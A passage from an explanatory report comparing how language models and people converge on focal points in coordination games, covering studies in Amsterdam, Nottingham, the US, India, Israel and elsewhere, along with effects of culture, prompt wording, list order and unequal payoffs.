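In another test, Aharon and colleagues measured how agreement changes when you mix a model's answers with people's. They drew 50 answers from people, 50 from GPT-oss-120B and 50 from the two combined. On the coordinate task, the combined sample's normalised agreement rate was 0.54 lower than people's own in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham.

The rule for pooled answers turns these differences into an upper limit on the match rate. In Amsterdam, people alone scored 1.85, so the combined sample scored 1.85 − 0.54 = 1.31, and

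match rate ≈ 2 × 1.31 − ½ (1.85 + model with model)

How often the model agrees with itself is unknown, but its normalised self-agreement rate can't be much below 1, the score for random choice. The higher that rate is, the lower the normalised match rate. A self-agreement rate of 1 gives a normalised match rate of about 1.2, so the true match rate was at most about 1.2. The same calculation works for the other tasks.

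| Task | People alone | Change when the model joins | Match between model and people, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | +0.09 | 1.4 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | −0.17 | 1.1 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | −0.54 | 1.2 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | −0.19 | 0.9 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | −0.68 | 1.1 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | −0.87 | 1.0 |

The figures in the last column are this report's calculations from the averages Aharon and colleagues published. The samples are small, but the figures are all close to chance. On the coordinate task, people matched each other about twice as often as random players would, while GPT-oss-120B matched people hardly more often than a random player would.

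GPT-oss-120B may have done considerably worse. If it agreed with itself as often as the Llama models agreed with one another, its match rates on the coordinate task would be about 0.6 in Amsterdam and 0.3 in Nottingham, which would mean it consistently chose options that people avoided. If it agreed with itself only at chance level, its answers were close to random, which could happen if it often chose an option by its position in a shuffled list.

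This result comes from one model that was told it was playing with another model. When the prompt instead described the partner as a person from the same city, adding the model still reduced agreement on the coordinate task, but by less.

### Open questions

Models did much better on the 12 open questions used by Ballestero and colleagues, who published the five most common answers from their American participants and from their 16 models. The next table shows the results for the coordinate task. Its last two columns give the agreement rate and the match rate, calculated from those top five answers. Both are slightly too low because they leave out rarer answers.

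| Topic | People's top answer | Models' top answer | Two people match | A model and a person match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | Rose, 84% | Rose, 94% | 71% | 79% |
| Colour | Blue, 60% | Blue, 82% | 44% | 54% |
| Food | Pizza, 43% | Pizza, 75% | 20% | 34% |
| Character trait | Honesty, 32% | Honesty, 57% | 12% | 20% |
| Letter | A, 73% | E, 50% | 54% | 37% |
| Shape | Square, 49% | Circle, 63% | 34% | 27% |
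| City | New York, 50% | Paris, 53% | 30% | 26% |
| Car manufacturer | Ford, 47% | Toyota, 98% | 29% | 23% |
| Disease | Cancer, 51% | Influenza, 33% | 28% | 12% |
| Month | November, 36% | January, 51% | 22% | 16% |
| Positive number | 2, 33% | 1, 79% | 17% | 17% |
| Athlete | Michael Jordan, 28% | LeBron James, 37% | 13% | 12% |

People and models had the same top answer on only four of the 12 topics. On those four, a model matched people more often than people matched each other, because it gave the shared answer more consistently. On most of the other eight, it matched people less often than they matched each other.

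Over all 12 topics, these gains and losses nearly cancel out. A randomly chosen answer from the models would match a randomly chosen American's answer about 30% of the time, compared with 31% for two Americans, even though the models had been told to match a model. This was still far below the maximum of 49%, which someone would reach by giving people's most common answer to every question.

The same calculation for the pick task gives a match rate of about 15% between a model and a person, compared with 14% between two people. Trying to match therefore roughly doubled the models' agreement with people, as it did people's agreement with each other, but it didn't make the two groups' top answers more alike. When picking, people and models shared a top answer on five topics: blue, rose, pizza, triangle and the letter A. When trying to match, people's top shape changed to the square and the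 models' to the circle. People's top letter was still A, while the models' changed to E. Both letters follow from sensible rules that leave only one answer, since A is the first letter of the alphabet and E is the most common letter in English text.

Several of the other differences seem to reflect the participants' country. They all lived in the United States, and they chose an American car maker, city and athlete. The models preferred Toyota and Paris. The footballers Lionel Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo made up 47% of the models' answers about athletes, but neither was in people's top five. The prompt didn't mention the United States, so it didn't steer the models toward American answers.

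On the number question, how well the models match people depends heavily on the sample. In the 1994 experiment, 40% of people trying to match wrote 1, but only 22% of the Americans did. The models chose 1 so often that they would have matched the 1994 group at least 32% of the time, nearly twice as often as they matched the Americans.

Three differences may explain why models did so much better here than on the Nottingham lists. Open questions don't list options, so a bias toward certain positions can't hurt performance. They also ask for typical members of everyday categories, which people write about often. The figures for the mixed pools describe only GPT-oss-120B, whereas this table averages over 16 other models. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these differences mattered most.

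### Do newer models come closer?

The models in both experiments are now fairly old. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) tested 105 models, some as recent as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In response to each of 96 prompts, a model had to name one member of a category, such as a tree or a tool, in a single word. Most models answered each prompt eight times. The models were not asked to match anyone else's answers, so this was a pick task.

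For comparison, Parikh used lists that American undergraduates made in about 2004. The students wrote down as many members of each category as they could, and Parikh counted only the first member on each list. This gives a human distribution for 20 of the categories, although the students' task wasn't quite the same as the models'.

Models gave the same answer far more often than the students did. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' answers for a tree, but only 31% of students wrote it first. On average, the top answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. The models also hardly ever gave some of the students' second most common answers. For a fruit, 14% of students wrote "orange" first, but only 3 of 828 answers from models were "orange".

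Neglecting second choices doesn't make a model worse at matching people, but models often had a different favourite from people. Parikh gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete human data. The models' winning answer matched the students' in only 5 of them. The models still mostly chose ordinary human answers, since 92% of their votes went to something that at least one student had written first.

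Countries were an exception, because the students agreed more than the models did. Two-thirds of the students named their own country, the United States. The models, which have no home country to start from, named it twice in 820 answers and spread most of the rest over Japan, France and Canada.

Parikh also found that models don't just give the word that appears most often in text. The answer they gave most often was the most frequent word, among all the answers that any model gave, in only 14 of the 96 categories. For example, "potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but carrot made up 92% of the answers for a vegetable and potato less than 1%. Word frequency does have some influence on which answers models give at all.

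Most of the crowding seems to develop during supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of training after a model has learned from general text, when developers train it on examples of good answers. Parikh followed three open series of models whose developers had published a version from each stage. In the largest, OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that agreed with the other models' favourite rose from 23% to 54% during fine-tuning and changed little afterwards. Some of this rise reflects the model learning to answer questions at all. But the preference was partly there before fine-tuning, when the model ranked the eventual favourite above the other leading candidates in 68% of categories.

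Newer models show little sign of approaching the variety of human answers. Later GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave answers that were more typical of models in general than earlier versions did. Claude models also became more typical until their fifth generation, when several became less so. But a less typical model isn't necessarily more human. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese in all eight runs, which would help it match a person only if that person also tended to say gouda.

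### Predicting what people say in surveys

None of these experiments asked a model directly what people would say. Researchers who study survey prediction do ask this, but their respondents answer for themselves, with no partner to match. Their results can show whether a model knows how people answer on their own, which is what someone trying to match a partner would reason from.

The earliest of these tests, *ProtoQA* (Boratko, Li and colleagues, 2020), is also the closest to a coordination game. It is based on the American game show *Family Feud*, in which contestants guess how 100 people answered questions like "Name something that people usually do before they leave the house for work". When the researchers asked 100 people this question themselves, 43 mentioned showering or cleaning and 30 mentioned breakfast.

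A model had to produce a ranked list of answers, and earned as many points as there were people who had given each one. The researchers divided its points by the most it could have earned with the same number of guesses. If it had only one guess and said breakfast, it would score 30/43, or 70%. That is its match rate divided by the ceiling, so the score doesn't punish a model for questions on which people disagree. (On the open questions from 2025, the corresponding figure is the average match rate of 30% divided by the average ceiling of 49%, or about 60%.)

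Boratko and colleagues collected 9,762 old questions from fan websites for training. For testing, they wrote 154 new ones and polled 100 Americans on each, so that no model could have seen the answers. They kept only questions on which the eight most popular groups of answers covered at least 85 of the 100 people, to remove the most unpredictable ones. The best system was GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, further trained on the old questions. That training improved it greatly, but it remained well behind people.

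Models have become far more capable since then, but recent scores on opinion surveys still look low. *AlignSurvey* (2025) tested models on three sets of survey data. Without examples, GPT-4o predicted 47%, 53% and 33% of the answers correctly, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted 42%, 47% and 34%. Adding a few examples improved either model by only about a percentage point.

You can't tell from these figures alone whether the models are bad at predicting people or people are hard to predict. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) includes a useful baseline in which the real answers are shuffled, so that each person's answer is predicted by somebody else's. A model that can't beat this baseline is no better at predicting an individual than a random respondent's answer would be. The same paper found that how well a model's answers match individual people's depends strongly on the method used to get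 them, so a low score may be partly due to the method.

Another test is to compare a model with a fresh group of people, as *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) did with samples of 100. A second human sample scored 0.99 at reproducing the overall distribution of answers, the part that matters most for focal points, while no language model scored above 0.90. The best models did slightly better than the second sample at reproducing how answers to different questions go together (0.78 against 0.73). Eight model set-ups also beat the average human sample on the overall score, but some parts of that score varied so much between human samples that a model could score higher than people without being more lifelike.

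A model can also predict how people's preferences shift without capturing how much their choices vary. *Beyond Averages* (2026) tested models against a 2010 experiment in which Koreans bought instant noodles under 12 different promotions. The data had never been public, so the models are unlikely to have learned the results in training. They reproduced fairly well how preferences changed from one promotion to another, but not how much individual purchases varied, and they did poorly on unusually large or small quantities.

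Some of the models' success may not require much knowledge of people. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compared Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT 5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small with simple programs that predict answers from how similar the questions are in meaning. Someone who agrees with one statement will often agree with another that means nearly the same thing. The language models didn't always beat these programs. The test used English questions on a narrow subject, so the result may not hold for other surveys, but few earlier studies had made this comparison.

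## Can models tell what is obvious in one culture and not in another?

When Americans named Ford and New York, and models named Toyota and Paris, each group may have correctly predicted what a partner of its own kind would say. An assistant that works with people in several countries has a harder task, because it has to predict when the obvious answer differs between groups. Experiments on people suggest that the answer differs a lot for some questions and hardly at all for others.

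### How people in different countries coordinate

*Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games* (Jackson and Xing, 2014) reports online experiments with over 1,000 people, most of them in India or the United States. Two players each chose one of three outcomes and earned nothing unless they chose the same one.

| Outcome | You earn | Your partner earns |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 30 cents | 30 cents |
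| Better for you | 50 cents | 20 cents |
| Better for your partner | 20 cents | 50 cents |

Most players chose the equal outcome, but players in India chose an unequal one more often than Americans did, sometimes the one that gave them only 20 cents. In *Culture influences strategy in online coordination game* (2014), a news release from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Jackson explains that people will settle for 20 cents if they think their partner is holding out for 50.

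Suppose your partner chooses the equal outcome with probability e and the one that favours themselves with probability s. You can expect 30e cents from choosing the equal outcome and 20s cents from choosing the one that favours your partner, so the second choice pays more only if s is more than 1.5 times e. If your partner chooses only between those two, you must think there is more than a 60% chance that they will choose the larger share. A player can therefore choose 20 cents while preferring 30, and a survey of what people in India consider a fair split might not predict that choice.

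Indian players could usually predict that other Indians would choose an unequal outcome, but they wrongly expected Americans to do so too. Americans made the same kind of mistake, expecting Indians to play like Americans. As a result, players predicted their partner's choice more accurately, matched more often and earned more when the partner came from their own population.

This wasn't a pure coordination game, because the outcomes paid different amounts. Some later comparisons between countries didn't use pure coordination games either. *Coordination Within and Across Two Cultures* (Camera, Gilmore and colleagues, 2024) found that Americans chose an efficient but risky action more often when their partner was Chinese, while Chinese men chose it less often when their partner was American. Adriani and Pompeo (2021) found that less educated players in India were more aggressive towards women,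 and highly educated men in Norway were more aggressive towards men. These results show that people adjust to who their partner is, but they give little evidence about which word or picture stands out in each country.

### Porridge or granola?

In *A notion of prominence for games with natural-language labels*, Sontuoso and Bhatia (2021) gave 40 people in the United States and 40 in the United Kingdom ten lists of three food words, and paid both players 10 pence whenever they chose the same word. Every list included a more American word and a more British one, going by how often each word appears in American and British books. For example, in the list of oatmeal, porridge and granola, granola is the most American and porridge the most British.

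Some participants learned which country their partner lived in. The table shows what they chose, averaged over the ten lists.

| What participants knew about their partner | Own country's word | Middle word | Other country's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the same country (23 people) | 50.0% | 29.1% | 20.9% |
| Nothing (37 people) | 41.6% | 27.3% | 31.1% |
| Lives in the other country (20 people) | 30.5% | 28.5% | 41.0% |

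People relied on their own country's vocabulary most when they knew their partner shared it. In the bottom row, some people may have switched to their partner's vocabulary, but this group was small and its choices didn't differ significantly from random ones.

Players choosing at random would match a third of the time. Sontuoso and Bhatia calculated that Americans who knew they had an American partner would match 55% of the time, and British participants who knew they had a British partner 43%. Pairs from different countries would match 37% of the time if they knew about the difference and 38% if they didn't, so knowing didn't help. One reason may be that adjusting to a partner works only if the partner doesn't also adjust. If an American says "porridge" to suit a British partner, who says "granola" to suit the American, they fail to match, just as they would have if each had used their own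 word. Players also read in the instructions that their partner "may or may not know" where they lived, which made matching harder.

### Differences that averages hide

*Collectivism-individualism* (Mizrahi, Laufer and Zuckerman, 2020) used a game without words. In the study, 93 students at an Israeli university and 95 at a Chinese one saw a series of boards with circles and two squares. Players assigned each circle to one of the squares, aiming to match an unknown partner from their own university on every circle. Over ten boards, the agreement rate averaged 0.52 in both groups.

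The averages were almost identical, but the groups found different boards easy. On one symmetrical board, the Israeli students agreed 74% of the time and the Chinese students 49%, which is about chance. With two possible answers, 74% agreement means that roughly 85% of the Israelis chose the same one. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that Israelis tend to favour the right-hand side in symmetrical games. Some students who write from right to left also favoured the upper right corner of Schelling's grid. On another board, where one circle lay exactly halfway between the squares, the Chinese students agreed 48% of the time and the Israelis 34%.

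The researchers relate the differences to how collectivist each society is. The experiment can't establish that link, because it compared students from only one university in each society, and the universities differ in many other ways. But it does show that a model could correctly predict a country's average level of agreement and still be wrong about which questions its people find easy.

In *An Experiment on Intercultural Tacit Coordination*, Abitbol (2009) sought as much variety as possible and gave versions of Schelling's puzzles to 199 people from 45 countries. They were all members of the TED talks' online community and did not play for money.

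| Answer | Schelling's respondents | Abitbol's international sample |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 86% | 69% |
| $50 and $50 | 88% | 83% |
| $1,000,000 | 29% | 26% |
| The number 1 | 40% | 8% |
| Upper left corner of the grid | 59% | 18% |
| The bridge on the map | 88% | 25% |
| Noon | Virtually all | 30% |

The mixed group chose the even split and the million dollars about as often as Schelling's Americans did. It chose the other answers less often, and most of them much less often. The group's mixed backgrounds may explain the difference, but the lack of a prize or the online format may also explain it. Abitbol had no group from a single country to compare under the same conditions.

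Abitbol also compared broad cultural groups within the sample and found almost no difference in what they chose. Only the question about the time of day showed a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level, and it barely did. With nine independent tests, at least one would reach that level by chance 37% of the time (1 − 0.95⁹). Telling people that their partner came from another culture made no significant difference to how well they agreed. But this is weak evidence that culture doesn't matter, because some groups were tiny (about 4% of the sample, or eight people, identified with African culture) and everyone read English and followed the same talks.

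The number question shows most clearly that a model's answer can match many people in one group but few in another. The models that Ballestero and colleagues tested mostly wrote 1. That answer would have matched at least 32% of the British students of 1994 but only 6% to 10% of Abitbol's sample, whose most popular number was 7.

### A prompt that places the model in Nottingham

Aharon and colleagues tried to give models the cultural background they lacked. In the coordinate task, their "culture" prompt for the Nottingham lists made three changes at once:

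- The model was now "from Nottingham".
- Its partner was a human from Nottingham, not another model.
- It had to choose an activity or object that both of them would like, as people from there.

The Amsterdam version was the same apart from the city. The next table shows normalised agreement rates under this prompt, with the change from the plain prompt in brackets.

| Task | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
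|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.34 (+0.32) | 2.98 (+1.21) |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 2.58 (+0.79) | 3.00 (+1.18) |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.59 (+0.35) | 2.80 (+0.88) |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.48 (+0.27) | 2.47 (+0.48) |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.47 (+0.46) | 2.58 (+0.47) |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.66 (+0.16) | 2.31 (+0.17) |

The prompt raised the models' agreement everywhere, but this didn't always make them more like people. When people in Amsterdam and Nottingham were just picking, they agreed only slightly more than chance, and the prompt moved the models further from that level. It seems to have given the models a single shared idea of what a local would like, although the real locals liked many different things.

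In the coordinate task, the models agreed almost perfectly on the time-of-the-week question, scoring 4.74 out of a maximum of 5 for five options. They nearly always chose Saturday night, as people in Nottingham did.

This result probably doesn't reflect local knowledge. The models also scored 4.67 in the pick task, where the prompt mentions no partner, so the change from a model partner to a human one can't explain the result. Saturday night is a good answer to "When would you like to do something?" in many places, and Aharon and colleagues attribute its appeal to what Saturday night means in most cultures. To find out whether the word "Nottingham" affected the result, you would have to run the same prompt with other cities, or with no city.

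A single question can also move the average quite a lot. If models split evenly between two options under the plain prompt, they would have scored 2.5 on this question. Going from 2.5 to 4.74 adds 0.16 to an average over 14 questions, about the whole gain the Llama and Qwen models made in the Nottingham coordinate task. Gains and losses on the other 13 questions may have roughly cancelled out.

### Did the models match people more often?

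The mixed pools of people and GPT-oss-120B give better evidence on this. The table shows how much adding the model changed people's normalised agreement rate under the plain prompt, the culture prompt and one that recommended choosing an option "entirely different from the others".

| Task | Plain prompt | Culture prompt | "Entirely different" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, guess | −0.17 | +0.31 | +0.34 |
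| Amsterdam, coordinate | −0.54 | −0.09 | +0.01 |
| Nottingham, guess | −0.68 | −0.45 | −0.40 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | −0.87 | −0.49 | −1.04 |

In the coordinate task, the culture prompt removed most of the loss in Amsterdam and a little under half of it in Nottingham. Some of this improvement could come from the model agreeing with itself more often, which also raises pooled agreement. If GPT-oss-120B agreed with itself as often as the Llama models agreed with one another under each prompt, the rule for pooled answers implies that its normalised match rate with people rose from about 0.6 to 1.3 in Amsterdam and from about 0.3 to 1.0 in Nottingham. If its self-agreement under the culture prompt was lower, say 2, the new match rates would be about 1.6 in Amsterdam and 1.3 in Nottingham.

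These are large improvements. But two people from the same city scored 1.85 in Amsterdam and 2.18 in Nottingham, and on the less favourable assumption, the model in Nottingham improved only from well below chance to chance.

The last column fits what people did in the two cities. Amsterdam players moved to the odd one out when they wanted to match, so an instruction to do the same made the model's choices more like theirs. Nottingham players mostly ignored the odd one out, and there the same instruction made the model a worse partner than the plain prompt did. The prompt writer would have to know beforehand which kind of reasoning local people use, and you can't infer that from the name of a city.

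### When local knowledge misleads

With the culture prompt and high reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 from the list of years because the football club Nottingham Forest won the league that year. People in Nottingham mostly chose 2000 or 1981, and Aharon and colleagues suggest that local events contributed to the popularity of 1981. The model's fact was correct, and the rule "choose the year that matters most here" does give a single answer, but it wasn't the one residents favored. What sets Nottingham apart from other places, and so comes up in writing about it, isn't necessarily what comes to mind for people who live there.

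The model chose red from a list of colours because it is Nottingham Forest's colour. Aharon and colleagues count this as overthinking too, but red may have been a good answer. In the 1994 experiment, 59% of the British students who were trying to match named red, and most of them probably didn't choose it because of football. A model can give the same answer as people for a different reason, and it will then probably fail on a similar question where the two reasons lead to different answers.

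The prompt about what somebody from Nottingham would like didn't help at all with the list of American states and Ontario. The models still tended to choose whichever place came first. Aharon and colleagues describe Florida as the most famous option, known for its beaches and theme parks even to people who know little about American geography. The prompt might have been expected to lead the models to choose it, since it is a popular holiday destination.

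People do sometimes settle on a local answer. When Hargreaves Heap and colleagues asked people at the university in Norwich to pick the same city as a partner from a list, the most common choice was Norwich, but it was London when the question was open. Norwich was obvious once it was listed and everyone knew that their partner was in the same town. A model would have to recognise when the setting makes a local option stand out, but the culture prompt pushes it towards local associations regardless.

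### Does the language of the prompt matter?

Language can affect focal points even where culture doesn't, because it changes the labels. Translation can reverse alphabetical order, as it does for "cat" and "dog" in German ("Katze" and "Hund"), and a translated word may be much rarer than the original.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested pairs of agents, built on five models, in games played in several languages with the payoffs multiplied by different amounts. How strongly the size of the payoffs affected cooperation depended on the language of the prompt. However, the Arabic and Chinese prompts also worded the players' objective differently from the others, so the paper attributes the difference to the prompts as a whole and doesn't treat it as evidence of a linguistic or cultural effect. Cooperating also differs from finding a focal point, since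 a player may know exactly what the partner will do and still decide not to cooperate.

A cleaner test would vary the language and the partner's country separately. A model could get the same list in English and in Dutch, with each version given once with a partner in Nottingham and once with a partner in Amsterdam. If its answer changes only with the language, it is responding to the words. Its answer would have to change with the partner to show that it distinguishes between what different people find obvious. The British and American food words show that two countries can differ even when they share a language.

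### From preferences to expectations

A model that could perfectly reproduce national surveys of favourite colours, foods and cities would still make mistakes in coordination games. A survey of the 1994 pickers would have predicted the flower that coordinators chose most often, but not the colour or number. Knowledge of national preferences is therefore useful when people try to match by choosing what is already popular, but misleading when they look for a rule.

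The same caution applies to word associations and typical examples, which are closer to the pick task than to the coordinate task.

When partners come from different countries, each also has to predict what the other expects of a foreigner. In Jackson and Xing's game, an assistant advising an American about an Indian partner would have to know that Indian players tend to choose unequal outcomes and that they wrongly expect Americans to do the same. A survey that asks people only about themselves can't reveal the second fact.

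### Who has been tested?

In the experiments described so far, researchers gave coordination tasks to people in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, India, Israel, China and Norway, and to Abitbol's international volunteers. Many participants were students, often from a single university. Latin Americans and Africans appear as groups only in Abitbol's sample, which included about 24 Latin Americans and about 8 Africans.

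The comparisons with models cover far fewer populations. Aharon and colleagues used answers from one Dutch and one English city. Ballestero and colleagues used answers from Americans and drew their models' personas from those same people, so their study doesn't test whether a model adapts to other countries.

Nor can the Amsterdam and Nottingham results, because the two cities had different lists. The most direct test would use one list and two populations, A and B. Let h_A and h_B be the shares of people in each who give answer x, and q_A and q_B the shares of the model's answers when its partner comes from A or B. Now add up how much better the model matches each population when it knows the right country than when it has the wrong one. The four match rates combine into

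D = Σ (h_A − h_B)(q_A − q_B)

where the sum runs over the answers. D is zero if the model ignores the partner's country, positive if its answers shift the way people's do, and negative if they shift the other way, as an exaggerated stereotype might make them do.

Sontuoso and Bhatia's food words would suit such a test, but they also show why a good score wouldn't be enough. Averaged over the lists, the Americans chose the American word 47% of the time and the British word 23%. The British participants chose the American word 39% of the time and the British word 35%, perhaps partly because some of them knew that they had an American partner. A model that always gave each partner their own country's word would score D = (0.4725 − 0.3875) + (0.3525 − 0.225), or about 0.21, a shift in the right direction. But it would match only 35% of the British participants, while one that gave everybody the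 American word would match 39%. When two populations give each answer at different rates but have the same favourite, a model matches more people by giving everybody that favourite.

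## How far do wording, order and payoffs change the answer?

In most of the games so far, players didn't care which answer they agreed on, but outside the laboratory people often do. Suppose you and another person have to name the same Chicago skyscraper, and each building pays one of you slightly more.

| | Other: Sears Tower | Other: AT&T Building |
|---|---|---|
| **You: Sears Tower** | 100, 102 | 0, 0 |
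| **You: AT&T Building** | 0, 0 | 102, 100 |

If both players got 100 for matching on either building, the Sears Tower would be the focal point because it is a famous landmark. Getting 2 more for matching on the AT&T Building should hardly matter. If you think the other person will say "Sears Tower" with probability p, your expected payoff is 100p if you say it too and 102(1 − p) if you name the AT&T Building. The Sears Tower is therefore the better choice as long as p is above 102/202, or about 50.5%, compared with 50% when the payoffs are equal.

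### A small conflict of interest

People react much more strongly than this. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) compared games with equal payoffs and games with slightly unequal ones. In one, students imagined playing the skyscraper game with somebody from the University of Chicago (instructions in the web appendix). Players often matched when the payoffs were equal, but often failed to when they differed even slightly. In the most extreme cases, a difference of 2% pushed the matching rate below that of random choice, according to *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019).

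Players can't do worse than chance just by ignoring the label. Let a be the share of people in your position who choose the Sears Tower, and b the share in the other position. A pair then matches with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) = ½ + 2(a − ½)(b − ½)

This is below one half only if one group leans towards the Sears Tower and the other towards the AT&T Building.

Crawford and colleagues explain the result with a level-k model in which level 0 players favour whichever option pays them more and use the label only to break ties. In the skyscraper game, two level 0 players usually fail to match because each tends to name their own favourite. Two level 1 players also fail to match, since each names their partner's favourite.

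Labels sometimes still work when payoffs differ, as the next table shows, so the explanation above is incomplete. The table covers six games with three options each, the first four from Crawford and colleagues and the last two from Faillo and colleagues. Each pair of numbers gives one player's payoff and then the other's.

| First option | Second option | Third option | Chose the third |
|---|---|---|---|
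| 6, 5 | 5, 6 | 5, 5 | 90% |
| 10, 5 | 5, 10 | 5, 5 | 83% |
| 6, 5 | 5, 6 | 7, 5 | 29% |
| 6, 7 | 7, 6 | 7, 5 | 7% |
| 10, 9 | 9, 10 | 9, 9 | 69% |
| 10, 9 | 9, 10 | 9, 8 | 6% |

In the first four games, the options were slices of a pie, and the third slice was a different colour from the others. In the last two, all the options were circles of the same colour, so only the payoffs made the third one different.

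The third option is the best plan for the pair in all six games. The first two options differ little except in who gains from them, so a pair that stuck to those two would match only about half the time. In the last game, each player would then earn 4.75 euros on average, while the third option would give them 9 and 8. Hardly anybody chose the third option in that game, but most people did when it gave both players 9 euros. The label-based and payoff-based accounts each fail in some of these games, and Faillo and colleagues doubt that any single theory will explain them all.

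People might use focal points more if they saw the conflict less clearly. Isoni and colleagues tested this with a game in which two players each claimed discs on a board, and earned money only if they didn't claim the same one. The obvious disc for each player to claim was the one nearest their base on the board. A disc might be worth £10 to one player and £11 to the other. In some pairs, both players saw all the values. In others, each player saw only their own values, or neither saw any exact values.

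Players who saw only their own values matched no more often than players who could see the conflict, and possibly less often. They couldn't ignore the numbers, although the numbers didn't help them match. Players who saw no exact values relied more on the nearest disc, but still matched less often than players who had no conflict.

Unequal payoffs can also mean both that one player earns more than the other and that the players want different outcomes. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) separated the two in *The Pizza Night Game*. In one game, both discs were worth £13 to one player and £8 to the other, so one player was bound to earn more, but neither had any reason to prefer one disc. People used focal points successfully in such games, so the main obstacle seems to be the conflict rather than the inequality. This is compatible with people's preference for the equal split in the table above,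 because players can't use equality to choose between outcomes that are equally unequal.

### Can a stronger focal point make up for the conflict?

In *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022) gave 210 people pies with one red slice and one or more white ones. The red slice stands out more among ten white slices than beside just one. In one game every slice paid both players 10. In another, the red slice paid 10.1 to one player and 10 to the other, while one white slice reversed these payoffs.

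| Slices in the pie | Equal payoffs: chose red | Equal payoffs: pairs matching | 10.1 and 10: chose red | 10.1 and 10: pairs matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 58% | 54% | 50% |
| 3 | 83% | 71% | 73% | 57% |
| 7 | 92% | 84% | 78% | 63% |
| 11 | 92% | 85% | 77% | 61% |

With two slices, a 1% difference in payoffs reduced matching to chance. Matching improved with more white slices, but even with eleven slices the payoff difference lowered people's matching rate by 24 percentage points.

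Each of these people saw only one kind of pie. Another 98 people saw all four kinds, and even on the two-slice pie with payoffs of 10.1 and 10, 85% of their choices were red. Rojo Arjona and colleagues think that people noticed how useful the red slice was on the larger pies and then applied the idea to the smaller ones. If so, predicting someone's answer requires knowing what they have just been doing as well as the question.

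However, players usually passed over the red slice when a white slice paid them both more. When the red slice paid each player 10 and one white slice paid each 11, only 4% of choices were red on the two-slice pie and 27% on the eleven-slice pie. In Hayler and colleagues' lever game, models differed on a similar choice between a big red arrow and a slightly higher payoff.

### Choosing whatever comes first

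Models also respond to an option's position in a list, which people use less, as they did with the four American states and Ontario. If Colorado had always been listed first, the models would have seemed to agree that it was the obvious answer. Changing the order shows that their choice had little to do with Colorado itself.

The models often explained that another model would probably choose the first option too. Aharon and colleagues call the rule "choose the first" largely uninformative, but it is a good rule if both players see the same list, because it picks out exactly one answer. The models weren't told that the order might vary. In Gneezy and Rottenstreich's experiment, people shuffled their own cards and knew that their partners had done the same. A fairer test would tell the models that their partner's list is in a different order.

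People aren't immune to order either, as Zuckerman and colleagues found when they reversed "Heads or Tails?".

The number of orders you use affects how well shuffling exposes the habit. Suppose a model always picks the first of five options, and you pool all its answers to a question.

| How the list appears | Average agreement rate | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| In one fixed order | 1 | 5 |
| In three random orders, 30 times each | 0.46 | 2.3 |
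| In a new random order every time | 0.20 | 1 |

Aharon and colleagues used three orders. If a model always picked the first option, two of its 90 answers would always match when they came from the same order, which has a probability of 29/89, or 0.326. Answers from different orders would match only if both orders began with the same option, which has a probability of 1/5. The overall probability of a match would be 0.326 + 0.674 × 0.2, or about 0.46.

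This matters for the models' scores under the plain prompt, such as the Llama models' 2.24 in Amsterdam and 2.50 in Nottingham when the goal was to match. If the options came in the same three orders for every model, a tendency to choose the first option could produce much of that agreement. It can't explain all of it, because some common answers, such as chocolate and the prime number 1979, clearly depended on what the options were. But a normalised rate above 2 isn't good evidence of a focal point until you know that the answer stays the same when the order changes.

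### Asking for the option that is different

Aharon and colleagues tried two prompts that gave models another rule to follow. One recommended choosing an option "entirely different from the others", such as one in a different category. The other listed the four properties from earlier programs (uniqueness, uniqueness complement, centrality and extremeness) and told the model to look for the only option with one of them. If several options qualified, the model had to prefer uniqueness, then extremeness, then centrality, then uniqueness complement.

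With the prompt about difference, models switched to Ontario, the only place on the list outside the United States. Their normalised agreement rate in the coordinate task was 2.86, almost the same as people's 2.88, but most of the people had said Florida.

On the list of prizes, models switched to "win nothing", while the overwhelming majority of people trying to match chose "win money". The table shows normalised agreement rates for that list, out of a maximum of 5.

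| Task | People | Models, plain prompt | Models, "entirely different" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 1.46 | 2.80 | 4.13 |
| Guess | 3.58 | 1.89 | 3.25 |
| Coordinate | 4.33 | 2.71 | 3.25 |

In the coordinate task, the prompt raised the models' agreement rate towards the human rate but moved their answers further from the human answer. A rate of 3.25 means that two model answers matched 65% of the time, up from 54%. It also means that at least 77% of the answers were "win nothing", leaving at most 23% for money. The models could therefore have matched a randomly drawn person at most 27% of the time, compared with at most 38% under the plain prompt.

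Models agreed more often because the prompt gave them all the same rule, and on these lists the rule clearly favored one option, though not the one people chose. "Win nothing" was a sensible choice for matching another model, since the prizes were only labels and every option earned the same points.

The label with uniquely negative associations might have worked as a focal point with other people, since Faillo and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which such labels often did. The participants in Nottingham didn't use it, but they may still have noticed it. Gneezy and Rottenstreich's participants could usually spot the odd one out even when they didn't use it to match others' choices.

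Over all the Nottingham lists, both prompts made models agree less in the coordinate task.

| Nottingham, coordinate task | Plain prompt | "Entirely different" prompt | Four-property prompt |
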